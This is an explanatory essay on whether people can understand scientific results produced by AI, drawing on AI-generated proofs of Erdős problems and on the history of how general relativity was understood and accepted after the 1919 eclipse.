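# Can humans understand a scientific breakthrough made by a machine? The precedent of relativity and the evidence so far

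## What does it mean to understand a scientific result?

Understanding a scientific result means grasping why it holds, well enough to explain it, predict what follows from it and use its ideas elsewhere. Verification is a smaller achievement because it establishes only that the result is correct, not why. For most of the history of science, the two came together because the person who found a result had usually understood it in the process and could teach it to others. AI systems have begun to produce results that people can verify without understanding them.

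This is clearest in mathematics. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) reports that a public database of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but a substantial number have no expert who has checked them and will vouch for them, and several of the people who submitted proofs say they are not qualified to do so. Tao thinks mathematicians may soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understands well enough to explain.

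People who discuss this prospect often compare it to general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Supposedly only three people understood the theory, yet physicists accepted it within a few years. The comparison is hard to judge because "understand" can mean several different things.

Suppose someone throws a sealed can of air on a fire. One bystander knows from a chemist that it will burst. Philosophers call this testimony, meaning belief that rests on a trusted person's word. Another bystander looks up the gas law, puts in the temperature and follows the arithmetic to a pressure the can cannot hold. He has verified the claim, but he may still not know why heat raises pressure. A third bystander, who pictures air as molecules striking the walls, knows that heat raises pressure because hot molecules move faster and hit harder. She can also say, without any arithmetic, that squeezing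 the same air into a smaller can would raise the pressure, because the molecules would reach the walls more often.

### A multiplication without words

On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, spoke to the American Mathematical Society about factoring large numbers. "Spoke" is generous. The historian Leo Corry (2015), in *From number theory to e-commerce*, describes how Cole went to the board and, saying nothing, multiplied 2 by itself step after step up to the sixty-seventh power, then subtracted 1. He moved over, as the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) recounts, and worked out a second product. The answers agreed:

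2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Anyone who can multiply can check this, and then has as much reason to believe it as Cole had. But the multiplication doesn't show how Cole found the factors, which took him "three years of Sundays", as he told the mathematician E. T. Bell in 1911. It also doesn't show why the number has those factors and no others.

The printed paper fills part of the gap. *On the factoring of large numbers* (Cole, 1903) starts from calculations by the French mathematician Édouard Lucas, which indicated that 2^67 − 1 was not prime. Lucas had devised a test that settles whether a number is prime without producing its factors, and nobody had yet found a factor of this one. To narrow the search, Cole worked out that any factor must leave a remainder of either 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608. Further conditions of a similar kind each halved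 the list of candidates. He sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers this way and found no factors.

So he tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, which would give the factors at once because x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y). Each condition now ruled out about three quarters of the candidates for x instead of half. After a last round of elimination, only x = 381,015,982,504 remained, and it gave the factors.

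Someone who has read the paper therefore understands more than someone who only watched the talk. She can see, for instance, that 193,707,723 could not be a factor, because it leaves a remainder of 3. Cole doesn't explain why these two numbers, out of all those with the right remainders, are the factors, and there may be no reason beyond the fact that they multiply to the right answer. A missing explanation does not always mean that somebody has failed to understand.

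### Seeing what follows without calculating

The woman who pictures the molecules in her head passes a test that two philosophers of science proposed in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003). Under this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms without doing exact calculations. Henk de Regt later built a fuller account on this, in which scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

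*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adopts this test because an outsider can apply it. The outsider can judge whether scientists have understood a new idea from what they do with it, without inspecting how they came by it. For example, an outsider could ask a physicist what happens to the pressure when the can shrinks, and see whether she answers without calculating first.

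De Regt's test has limits. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of his book, notes that he offers only a sufficient condition, so a person who fails the test may still understand in some other way. The review also raises the concern that the test is too easy to pass, since a just-so story invented to fit what everyone already knew can be intelligible, consistent and in line with the observations, and it is hard to see why it should count as understanding. Prediction alone is not enough either. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* points out that a person may predict how a thing will behave without being able to put that knowledge into words, whereas science also requires the ability to explain.

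The words "in a given context" matter because de Regt finds, across nearly three centuries of physics, that mechanical models and visualisation made theories intelligible in some periods but not in others. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (2026) notes that many scientists find a theory easier to work with when they can visualise it, but that de Regt's account doesn't require them to. On his account, a theory is intelligible to particular scientists if they can work with it using the skills they have. "Nobody understands it" is therefore a claim about particular people at a particular date, and it can become false without any change in the theory.

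De Regt was writing about theories of nature, and a proof is not quite that. In his Stanford keynote, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao suggests a more practical test for mathematics, which is whether someone can give a talk on the proof and take questions from the audience. Cole's silent performance would have done poorly on the first part of this test, though his paper suggests that he could have answered questions.

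### Opaque discoverers and opaque results

The usual word for the opposite condition is opacity, and the standard definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was thinking about computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the steps that bear on whether its output deserves belief. Humphreys added a stronger case, essential opacity, in which the person's own nature makes it impossible to know them all. A proof in Hungarian is opaque to someone who reads only English, but she can take lessons. No lessons would let her survey, one at a time, the billions of operations in a weather simulation. (Whether any result, as opposed to a long computation, is closed to human beings for good is a much harder question.)

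Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, agrees that simulations contain too many computations for a person to go through, but argues that the definition is too narrow to capture all of their opacity. This seems reasonable, since someone could know every step and still not understand the simulation. Language models are opaque even under the narrow definition. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) observes that neither users nor engineers can currently survey, in real time, the steps that lead to a model's output.

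A result may be perfectly clear even if the model that produced it is opaque. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes physicists who use machine-learning systems without being able to say exactly how a system arrived at a result. This limits their understanding of the system that made the discovery, but not necessarily their understanding of the result.

Erdős, for example, had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and in particular whether this number must grow only barely faster than n. In 2026, a team from OpenAI showed that it need not, using an AI-made construction in which the number of pairs grows like n^(1+c) for some fixed c above zero. Mathematicians have since published several expositions of the construction, but how the model found it is less clear. Tao complains that it is quite hard to see how current AI tools solve problems,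 especially when a company keeps their inner workings secret.

People can also understand how a machine makes a discovery without understanding the result. Eureqa, a program that looked for patterns in large sets of data, used a method its makers understood well. It bred candidate equations and kept the ones that fitted the data. It rediscovered known laws of physics but, as Slate reported in 2013, it also produced equations that no one really understood.

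### Three reasons why a result is hard to follow

The simplest reason is bad writing. Tao describes a correct ten-page proof of one of Erdős's problems by Liam Price and GPT, OpenAI's language model. One of its key steps is Mertens's theorem, a standard fact about prime numbers that a human author would have cited in half a line. The text proves the theorem from scratch without naming it, so a reader mistakes a routine step for the main idea. She can follow every step and still misunderstand why the result holds.

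Tao also worries about writing that is too smooth. Human authors tend to slow down, apologise or take unusual care at the steps they found hard, which shows readers where to pay attention. In a polished AI text, hard and routine steps can look equally easy. As a young man, Tao covered the papers of Jean Bourgain, a famously difficult author, with frustrated notes, and working through them taught him how Bourgain thought. The mathematical physicist Nichol Furey, by contrast, told Malone that human authors in mathematics and physics often write too opaquely, while AI systems write with their audience in mind. Bad writing is the easiest of the obstacles to fix, provided that somebody understands the result well enough to rewrite it.

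The length of a proof is a harder obstacle to overcome. The four colour theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The first accepted proof, from 1976, reduced the problem to a set of configurations (1,936 according to *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025)), and a computer checked each of them. A mathematician can learn the plan of this proof and work through any one case, but she cannot grasp the whole. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists the theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, among results whose proofs no person could verify alone.

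Mathematicians eventually verified both with proof assistants. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formal proof, which is a proof written out in full in a logical language. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) lists Lean, Rocq and Isabelle as examples. Lean matters most for the AI-made proofs of 2026. A formal check means readers don't have to rely on the author's reputation or diligence, but it may not help them understand the result. Tao imagines a program that turns the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, into a million lines of tangled but valid Lean code, from which people would learn only that the classification is true.

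A short, well-written result can also baffle the people who care about it if its ideas are foreign to them. Erdős's question about unit distances concerns dots on a sheet of paper. The OpenAI construction answers it with rather advanced algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao set out to recover the result with as little of this theory as possible.

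"Digestion" is his word for the work that remains once a proof is known to be correct: simplifying it, drawing out the main ideas and connecting them with what people already know, until someone can teach it to graduate students. (In his essay the word also takes in refereeing, publication and the slow passage into textbooks.) Here the work paid off. Tao found that Erdős's own construction, decades old, and the new one follow the same recipe with different settings. Both build their points out of a number system of some degree D, which is roughly its number of dimensions, and both use a product of t prime numbers. By a rough calculation the number of unit distances comes out near

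n^(1 + log 2 / log t)

Erdős kept D fixed and let t grow, so the exponent falls back towards 1, whereas the OpenAI construction keeps t fixed and lets D grow, so the exponent stays above 1. Tao acknowledges that the formula is a heuristic, and the full proof has to overcome technical difficulties that it leaves out. But the formula lets a reader see quickly why the new construction improves on the old one, which is very nearly what de Regt asks for.

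### Whose understanding?

Cole understood his own factorisation, but some people now post AI-generated proofs that they can neither check nor understand, so we can no longer safely assume that at least one person knows why a result works. It is common for only a few specialists to understand a result while the rest of their profession takes it on trust, and most mathematicians could not give a talk on most theorems. The public has always taken nearly all of science on testimony.

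It is harder to say what understanding means for a whole profession, because a profession can use and build on a result that few of its members have studied. Usually somebody has studied it, and the others could ask that person. But libraries of formal proofs that AI agents write and maintain may grow faster than anyone can read them. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026), which sets out a design for such libraries, acknowledges that it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

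## How many people understood relativity?

The claim that only three people understood relativity began as a joke. On 6 November 1919, the Royal Society and the Royal Astronomical Society met in London to hear the results of two British expeditions to observe that year's solar eclipse. The results favoured Einstein. As the audience was leaving, Ludwig Silberstein, a physicist who had written an early book on relativity, went up to Arthur Eddington, the Cambridge astronomer who had led one of the expeditions. Silberstein said Eddington must be one of three people in the world who understood general relativity. When Eddington demurred, Silberstein told him not to be modest, and Eddington replied, "On the contrary, I am trying to think who the third person is!"

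The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar (1978), in his *Oppenheimer memorial lecture*, recalls hearing Eddington tell this story by the fire at Trinity College, Cambridge, over Christmas 1933. The story was then fourteen years old and depended on Eddington's memory of his own reply. Miller (2005), in *Stargazer who sits in Albert's shadow*, says the two men met "some years later" and that Silberstein spoke jokingly. Neither man was trying to count the people who understood relativity, and Silberstein, who had written a book on it, may well have expected to be named as the third.

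The number twelve comes from a newspaper. Four days after the meeting, the New York Times' *Lights All Askew in the Heavens* (1919) carried the subheading "A Book for 12 Wise Men" and reported that Einstein had told his publishers no more than twelve people could comprehend the book. A correspondent brought this up with him in Berlin three weeks later. The New York Times' *Einstein Expounds on His New Theory* (1919) reports that he laughed good-naturedly but still insisted that it was hard to make himself understood by laymen. He may have made the original remark in fun, or a reporter may have invented it. By the mid-1930s, one Philadelphia publishing house put the number at nine, according to a recollection by the designer Buckminster Fuller that appears in a forum thread, *List of people who understand relativity*. Fuller had written three chapters on Einstein, and his publishers objected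 that he was not on any of the lists of people who understood Einstein.

In *The Character of Physical Law*, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected the idea that only twelve people had once understood relativity. He granted that Einstein might have been the only one before he wrote his paper, but thought that once people had read it, "certainly more than twelve" understood the theory "in some way or other".

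That is a generous standard, and Feynman doesn't say which of Einstein's two theories of relativity he means. Special relativity, from 1905, describes how measurements of time and distance differ between observers moving steadily relative to one another, and school algebra is enough to derive its best-known results. General relativity, from 1915, is a theory of gravity in which matter curves space and time, and the curvature affects how things move. By 1919 physicists had been working with the special theory for more than a decade. Newspapers called both theories "relativity", but Silberstein's remark was about the general theory, so the question here is how many people understood that one.

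### The people who were already using it

Anyone who got a new result out of general relativity in its first years presumably understood a good deal of it. At the centre of the theory are Einstein's field equations, which physicists now usually write as

R_μν − ½ R g_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν

The left side describes how space and time curve at a point, and the right side describes the matter and energy there. Each small Greek letter stands for any of four directions, one of time and three of space, so this line is shorthand for ten equations. They are hard to solve, and in November 1915 Einstein had only approximate solutions.

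Karl Schwarzschild, a German astronomer serving on the Russian front, found the first exact solution to Einstein's equations within weeks of their publication. It gives the gravity around a single round body such as the Sun. He died in May 1916. In Leiden, Johannes Droste found the same solution independently and worked out how particles and light move around the body. His teacher Hendrik Lorentz recast the theory in geometrical terms and lectured on it. Willem de Sitter, also in Leiden, calculated its consequences for astronomy and in 1917 described a universe that satisfied the equations but contained no matter, a result Einstein disliked.

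The mathematicians were at least as quick. David Hilbert, in Göttingen, was deriving field equations from a single general principle in the same month as Einstein. His colleagues Felix Klein and Emmy Noether worked on the puzzling status of energy in the new theory, which led Noether to her theorem connecting conservation laws with symmetries. In Italy, Tullio Levi-Civita found a way to picture curvature. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, along the equator for a quarter of the globe, and back to the pole without ever turning it, it ends up pointing in a different direction. The size of the difference measures how curved the surface is. Hermann Weyl, in Zurich, built on this idea to try to bring electromagnetism into the same geometry.

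Others solved particular problems. Hans Reissner and Gunnar Nordström each calculated the gravitational field of an electrically charged body. Josef Lense and Hans Thirring worked out that a spinning body drags nearby orbits slightly with it. At eighteen, Wolfgang Pauli published on the energy of the gravitational field. Eddington, who observed the eclipse, had also written a full technical account of the theory.

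With Einstein, that makes sixteen people, fifteen of whom were alive when Silberstein made his remark. Sixteen is a minimum, because the list is incomplete and readers who followed the theory but published nothing on it left little trace. The number soon grew. J. T. Jebsen, W. Alexandrow and George Birkhoff, none of whom is among the sixteen, independently proved the same theorem between 1921 and 1923, as a contributor to another forum thread, *Only Three People Understand General Relativity*, points out. They showed that the gravity outside a round body is always the one Schwarzschild found, even if the body is swelling or shrinking.

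### Why most physicists could not read it

Even several times sixteen is a small number for a theory meant to replace Newton's. One reason so few people understood it was the mathematics. Most flat maps of the world make Greenland look far too big, and anyone who wants true distances has to correct for the stretching by an amount that varies from place to place. The symbol g_μν in Einstein's equations is a similar correction for space and time, made up of ten numbers at every point. Einstein also wanted laws that would keep the same form whichever map of space and time a physicist chose.

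The rules for writing such laws are now called tensor calculus. Levi-Civita and his teacher Gregorio Ricci had worked them out by about 1900, but they were not part of a physicist's training. Even Einstein needed help from a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann. According to the Royal Astronomical Society's obituary of Eddington, reprinted in the history of mathematics archive MacTutor, many British scientists suspended judgement on general relativity partly because they did not know this calculus. J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron and president of the Royal Society, closed the November meeting by admitting that nobody had yet stated the theory in clear language. He also admitted in print that there was much in its mathematics that he did not claim to understand.

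Chandrasekhar thought the theory's reputation for difficulty was a myth and had done it "immeasurable harm". In his view, general relativity is no harder than many other branches of physics, and quantum mechanics also required mathematics that was new to physicists. He had mastered both, which may have coloured his judgement, but how quickly others learned general relativity once they had something to learn from suggests he was broadly right.

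The other reason was the First World War, which made German journals unavailable in the English-speaking world, as American Scientist's *Judging Einstein* explains. The theory reached British physicists through the neutral Netherlands, when de Sitter sent Einstein's work to Eddington. The obituary dates this to 1917, but that looks too late, because Eddington lectured on relativity to the British Association in 1916, according to MacTutor's *Arthur Stanley Eddington*.

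### Learning it from books and lectures

De Sitter also explained the theory in three long papers in the Royal Astronomical Society's *Monthly Notices*, which Earman and Glymour (1980) date to 1916 and 1917. Eddington's *Report on the Relativity Theory of Gravitation* followed in 1918. The obituary calls the *Report* the first account in English, which overlooks de Sitter's papers, but it was the first available to British physicists as a book.

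The Germans also had textbooks by then, including Weyl's *Raum, Zeit, Materie* (1918) and Pauli's long survey (1921). Lessel (2026), in *On the Utility of Textbooks in Understanding the Renaissance of General Relativity*, quotes the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld on an "apparently insatiable demand" for popular and technical explanations. She names at least eight technical books on relativity published between 1918 and 1923, including one from Brazil and one from Harvard, which suggests that publishers expected more than twelve readers.

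Eddington lectured on general relativity at Cambridge and turned the lectures into *The Mathematical Theory of Relativity* (1923), which Einstein called "the finest presentation of the subject in any language". The historian Andrew Warwick, in *Masters of Theory* (2003), treats this teaching as the main way Cambridge mastered the theory. Mathematics students there had long learned by working through hard problems under supervision, and relativity became another subject with lectures, exercises and examination questions. Warwick's account suggests why so few people understood the theory from a published paper alone. A reader could agree with every line of a paper and still be unable to calculate an orbit, because that skill comes mostly from practice and from having someone nearby to correct mistakes.

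The general public had more trouble with relativity. When Einstein lectured at Princeton in 1921, people asked for 650 tickets, and a New York newspaper ran the headline "650 More People Would Understand Relativity", according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Einstein at Princeton*. They did not understand it, and most soon stopped coming. In Smithsonian magazine's *One Hundred Years Ago, Einstein's Theory of General Relativity Baffled the Press*, the historian Diana Kormos-Buchwald says that 400 people came on the first day, 200 on the second and 50 on the third, and that the room was almost empty on the fourth. In an interview that year, quoted in Physics Today, Einstein said that "the mystery of nonunderstanding" appealed to the crowds. The Princeton lectures became one of Lessel's eight textbooks and are still in print.

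*Scientific American* offered $5,000 for the best popular essay on Einstein's theories, and 120 entries arrived on a single morning. A mailing-list post, *Einstein, Hawking, and a myth about relativity*, presents the contest as proof that far more than a dozen people understood general relativity. The contest is weak evidence, since someone can write a good popular essay on the theory without being able to solve any of its equations.

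### What the experts had not understood

So Feynman was right about how many people understood relativity. But Einstein and the people on the list had not yet understood some of the most important things in the theory.

Schwarzschild's solution contains the expression

1 − 2GM/(c²r)

where M is the mass of the body and r is, roughly, the distance from its centre. When r equals 2GM/c², a length now called the Schwarzschild radius, this expression is zero. Another part of the solution divides by it, so the formula breaks down. For the Sun the radius is about three kilometres. That is deep inside the Sun, where the solution doesn't apply anyway, and for years most physicists could ignore the problem. Those who thought about a body small enough to fit inside its own Schwarzschild radius tended to suppose that space itself came to an end there, or that nature would never allow such a body to form.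 Einstein argued for the second view in a paper of 1939. In the same year J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated that a heavy enough star could collapse past the radius.

Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and cosmologist, showed in the early 1930s that the fault at the Schwarzschild radius is in the coordinates, the labels that Schwarzschild's formula uses for places and times, and not in space itself, but few people took notice. Longitude has a similar fault at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet although the ice is ordinary. The radius still matters physically, because light from inside it cannot get out. *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (Goenner, 2016) dates the idea of such a boundary, the event horizon, to work by Wolfgang Rindler in 1956 and David Finkelstein in 1958, about forty years after Schwarzschild found his formula.

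Gravitational waves caused similar confusion. Einstein had predicted these ripples in space and time in 1916, using an approximation. In 1936 he and his assistant Nathan Rosen looked for an exact solution for them, found that their formula broke down in places, and concluded that the waves did not exist. They sent a paper to the *Physical Review*, whose referee, Howard Robertson, saw that the problem again came from the coordinates. Einstein was offended that the editor had shown the paper to anyone and withdrew it. He learned of the mistake and reversed the conclusion before a version was published elsewhere the next year. Specialists kept arguing until the late 1950s about whether the waves could carry energy.

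Nobody in 1919 would have passed de Regt's test on black holes or gravitational waves, which are now among the best-known consequences of general relativity. Einstein understood enough to create the theory and get correct predictions from it, but he was still getting gravitational waves wrong twenty years after he proposed them. Zero would have been a more accurate count of the people who fully understood the theory than Silberstein's three.

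### The low-water mark

Many physicists lost interest in general relativity, so experts' understanding of it did not improve steadily. The historian Jean Eisenstaedt called the years from the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s the theory's "low-water mark". According to *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026), physicists in that period regarded the theory as mathematically demanding and physically marginal, and few of them studied it. Quantum mechanics, which arrived in 1925, gave them far more to work on. Within the solar system, the predictions of general relativity differed only minutely from those of Newton's theory, so there was little to measure.

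Lessel finds that almost none of the early books on relativity had a new edition or even a reprint between 1925 and the end of the Second World War, apart from Einstein's own popular account. Teaching also declined in places. The University of Chicago did not offer a single course on general relativity from 1936, when Chandrasekhar joined, until 1961, and he did not think Chicago was unusual.

Goenner objects that the low-water mark is largely a projection from the present into the past. Important results kept coming, including work on the expanding universe, the bending of light by galaxies and Oppenheimer's collapsing star. In the bibliographies he consulted, the number of papers on relativity rose only from about 12 a year between 1925 and 1955 to about 15 a year over the following decade. But he also notes that the output of physics as a whole was doubling roughly every fifteen years.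 A subject whose output stayed constant from 1925 to 1955 would therefore have fallen to about a quarter of its original share of physics. Both historians can be right, because a small group went on making progress while the average physicist became less likely to know what that group was doing.

The revival is usually dated to a 1955 conference in Bern marking fifty years of special relativity. Young researchers began to move between the scattered groups that worked on the theory, taking problems and methods with them. In the 1960s astronomers discovered quasars and pulsars, which they could not explain without general relativity. By Goenner's figures, the number of physicists in the United States with doctorates in astrophysics and relativity rose from 65 in 1964 to 257 in 1970. Lessel finds that nearly every head of a leading research centre in the revival eventually wrote a textbook,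 and that they differed widely over what the theory was fundamentally about.

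## How was general relativity accepted by people who could not follow it?

Einstein's field equations are hard to solve, but some of their results are simple. By 1916 the theory had supplied three numbers that astronomers could check by observation. They could do this without knowing how the numbers were derived, and some did. Clarence Chant, a Toronto astronomer, directed a Canadian expedition in 1922 to find out whether the Sun bends starlight. In a letter the following April, quoted in *Relativity and Eclipses* (Earman and Glymour, 1980), he complained that people asked him almost daily to explain Einstein and that he had to "plead ignorance" of how the results were obtained.

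### Three numbers to look for

According to general relativity, a ray of light that grazes the edge of a body with mass M and radius R turns through an angle of

4GM/(c²R)

where G is the constant in Newton's law of gravity and c is the speed of light. For the Sun, GM/c² comes to 1.48 kilometres and R is 696,000 kilometres. The angle is therefore 4 × 1.48 ÷ 696,000, or 0.0000085 radians, which is 1.75 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and 1.75 of them is about the width of a 2.5-centimetre coin seen from three kilometres away.) A ray that passes twice as far from the Sun's centre bends half as much. To someone on Earth, the star seems to have moved slightly outwards from the Sun.

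The important part of the formula is the 4, which was a 2 in Einstein's 1911 calculation, before he had the full theory. He based that calculation on the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody inside a closed box can tell gravity from acceleration, which implies that light falls as everything else does. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* notes that the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar value in 1804 using Newton's physics. The full theory doubles this value because the Sun also curves the space the light passes through. Astronomers could therefore look for no bending, a "Newtonian" 0.87 arcseconds, or Einstein's 1.75.

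Checking the derivation would not have reassured them much. Einstein reached the right answer in his published argument of 1916, but he treated a speed that depends on the choice of coordinates as the real speed of light. In his *Report* of 1918, Eddington pointed out this flaw but, as Earman and Glymour note, then gave the same argument anyway.

The second number concerns Mercury, whose oval orbit slowly swivels, so that its closest point to the Sun moves round. Most of this movement comes from the pull of the other planets. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that some was left over, and astronomers spent decades looking for an undiscovered planet that might cause it. General relativity adds a swivel on each orbit of

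6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

where a is Mercury's average distance from the Sun, 57.9 million kilometres, and e is 0.206, a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. This is a little over a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury goes round about 415 times in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds, almost exactly the amount left over.

The third prediction was that light loses energy as it climbs away from the Sun, which shifts the lines in its spectrum towards the red by about two parts in a million. Most people who looked for this redshift before 1919 had not found it.

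### The eclipse of 29 May 1919

Stars close to the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse, and the first attempts to photograph them for this purpose failed. Rain ruined the attempt in Brazil in 1912. In 1914 the German astronomer Erwin Freundlich reached Russia as the First World War began, and the Russians interned him. The failures were lucky for Einstein, because until late 1915 he was still predicting half the right value.

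In 1917 Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, pointed out that the eclipse of 1919 would be much better because the Sun would be in front of an unusual number of bright stars. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) adds that it would last about six minutes, a long time for an eclipse. Dyson wanted Eddington to lead one of the expeditions, but Eddington was a Quaker who intended to refuse military service. Dyson persuaded the Home Office to exempt him on condition that he went if the war ended in time.

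The method was to photograph the stars during the eclipse, photograph them again at night when the Sun had moved away, and measure how far each star had shifted between the two plates. Einstein's theory predicted a shift of at most about a fortieth of a millimetre on the best plates. A slight change of focus between the two dates would also shift the stars, by enlarging or shrinking the whole picture. But a change of scale moves the outermost stars most, whereas gravity moves the innermost ones most, so an astronomer with enough stars and sharp enough images can separate the two effects.

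Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920), in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*, describe what happened. Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil, where they set up on the racecourse of the Jockey Club and had a mostly clear view. Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took one telescope to the island of Principe, off West Africa, and had a thunderstorm that morning followed by cloud. Only two of their sixteen plates were any use. The three telescopes gave these results, in arcseconds at the Sun's edge:

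| Telescope | Plates used | Stars per plate | Deflection | Probable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 7 | 7 | 1.98 | 0.12 |
| Principe, astrographic | 2 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.30 |
| Sobral, astrographic | 16 | up to 12 | 0.93 | none given |

An astrographic telescope is built to photograph wide fields of stars. The probable error is a margin that the true error has an even chance of falling within.

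The third result is close to the Newtonian value, but the expedition's report gives it little weight because the images were out of focus. The night after the eclipse, the observers at Sobral developed four of the astrographic plates and found the stars blurred. They blamed the Sun's heat for distorting the mirror that fed light into the telescope, and wrote that it "seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates". By July the telescope was back in focus, although nobody had adjusted it. The heat might have changed the scale of the pictures or only blurred them. If the scale did not change, the same plates give 1.52 arcseconds instead of 0.93.

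### The quarrel over the plates

Earman and Glymour think Dyson and Eddington claimed too much. The results from all three telescopes together give a best estimate between Newton's value and Einstein's, while the best set alone gives one noticeably higher than Einstein's. They find it hardest to justify counting the Principe plates while discounting the Sobral astrographic ones, which had more stars, better images and about the same scatter. William Campbell, director of the Lick Observatory in California, had made the same complaint in 1923, writing that "the logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear".

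Eddington's answer was that he could work out the scale of his plates separately, using a different patch of sky that he had photographed from Principe and a colleague had photographed from Oxford. With the scale known, he had to detect a difference of about 0.6 arcseconds between Newton's prediction and Einstein's, instead of about 0.3. The temperature on the island had also hardly changed, so heat was unlikely to have spoiled the focus.

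Critics who accuse Eddington of bias question his motives as well as his arithmetic. He was convinced of the theory before he sailed, admitted that he was "not altogether unbiased", and hoped that a British test of a German theory would help to reconcile the two countries' scientists. But the historian Daniel Kennefick, in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), finds no reason to think that personal bias distorted the analysis. According to *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020), Kennefick firmly established that the two expeditions measured their plates separately. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) explains that it was Dyson who rejected the astrographic plates, after consulting Davidson, who had distrusted the instrument before anyone analysed the data. Dyson did not share Eddington's enthusiasm,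 and had thought the theory "too good to be true".

In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine and a computer. The 4-inch plates gave 1.90 arcseconds, with an error of 0.11, and the rejected plates gave 1.55, with an error of 0.34. The second figure is close to what Dyson's team had got by assuming that the scale had not changed. This could not have persuaded anybody in 1919, but it suggests that Dyson was right to distrust the 0.93 figure.

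Some of what Eddington did afterwards is harder to excuse. His books, for years the most widely read accounts in English, gave the results as 1.98 and 1.61 and never mentioned the third set. Readers who relied on him to explain the theory were also relying on him for the evidence. The original paper did include the third result, 0.93, and a note with its photograph of the eclipse (reproduced on the photography site Luminous-Lint) offered prints to astronomers who wanted to judge the quality of the images for themselves.

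### A law without a theory

Few people at the meeting of 6 November 1919 could judge the evidence for themselves. J. J. Thomson, who chaired the meeting, said it was "difficult for the audience to weigh fully the meaning of the figures". But Dyson and Eddington had studied the material and thought it decisive, and Thomson was willing to accept their judgment. He relied on their testimony because he could neither follow the theory nor check the measurements on the spot.

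Ludwig Silberstein, whose joke about the three people dates from the same period, was more skeptical. He said that astronomers could look for the redshift many times a year, even in England, and that the predicted shift was at least forty times the error of a modern measurement. If they still did not find it, "the whole theory collapses", and the observed bending of starlight would need another explanation.

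Eddington replied that the eclipse had confirmed Einstein's law of gravitation, the formula for how light travels near the Sun, but not necessarily the theory behind it. Dyson and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that if the redshift really were absent, the theory would need considerable changes, but they think the law would survive because it works for both Mercury and light. They also rule out bending by gas around the Sun. One solar radius above the surface, the gas would have to bend light as strongly as air at nearly a hundredth of normal pressure, which would make it far too dense to be credible.

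So physicists could accept the formula while reserving judgement on curved space and time. Silberstein was right that this was an awkward position, because without the theory there was no particular reason to believe the formula. Still, in 1919 it was reasonable for someone who couldn't follow the theory to believe the formula.

Within a year of the eclipse announcement, several observers reported finding the redshift. A few spectral lines had always shifted by roughly the right amount, and Earman and Glymour argue that after the eclipse people became willing to disregard the lines that hadn't. If so, the redshift was hardly an independent confirmation, since news of the eclipse had made observers more hopeful of finding it. The question remained open until 1960, when Robert Pound and Glen Rebka settled it in a laboratory.

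### A second opinion from California

Campbell was a good person to repeat the eclipse test, because he had already come out against Einstein. His observatory had photographed the American eclipse of June 1918 with borrowed lenses, because the war had stranded its own in Russia and they had not yet arrived back. In July 1919 he told the Royal Astronomical Society that the results ruled out Einstein's larger value. Then he began to doubt them. The star images were double, and his colleague Heber Curtis had made many mistakes in the calculations. Campbell spent about two years remeasuring the plates and never published a result.

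In 1922 he took better cameras to Wallal, on the coast of Western Australia, and photographed dozens of stars, where the 4-inch lens at Sobral had recorded seven. The following spring he and Robert Trumpler announced a deflection of 1.72 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.11. This was a much better measurement than any from 1919, and it came from someone who had expected a different answer and was known for holding back data until he was sure of it.

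It did not convince Curtis, who had predicted in 1920 that the theory would be in "the discard" within ten years. He conceded that there might be a deflection but said he wasn't ready to accept the theory. "I'm a heretic," he told Chant. Einstein's figure for the bending of light made general relativity famous within a few years, but later expeditions got a variety of results, most of them slightly too high, and the American Physical Society says most physicists did not accept the figure until the 1960s.

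### The prize that left relativity out

The Nobel committee for physics was among those who had not yet accepted relativity. In November 1922 Einstein received the prize for 1921, for his services to theoretical physics and especially for the law of the photoelectric effect, which describes how light knocks electrons out of metal. In its letter to him about the award, the Academy said it had not taken relativity into account and would consider the theory's value once somebody had confirmed it.

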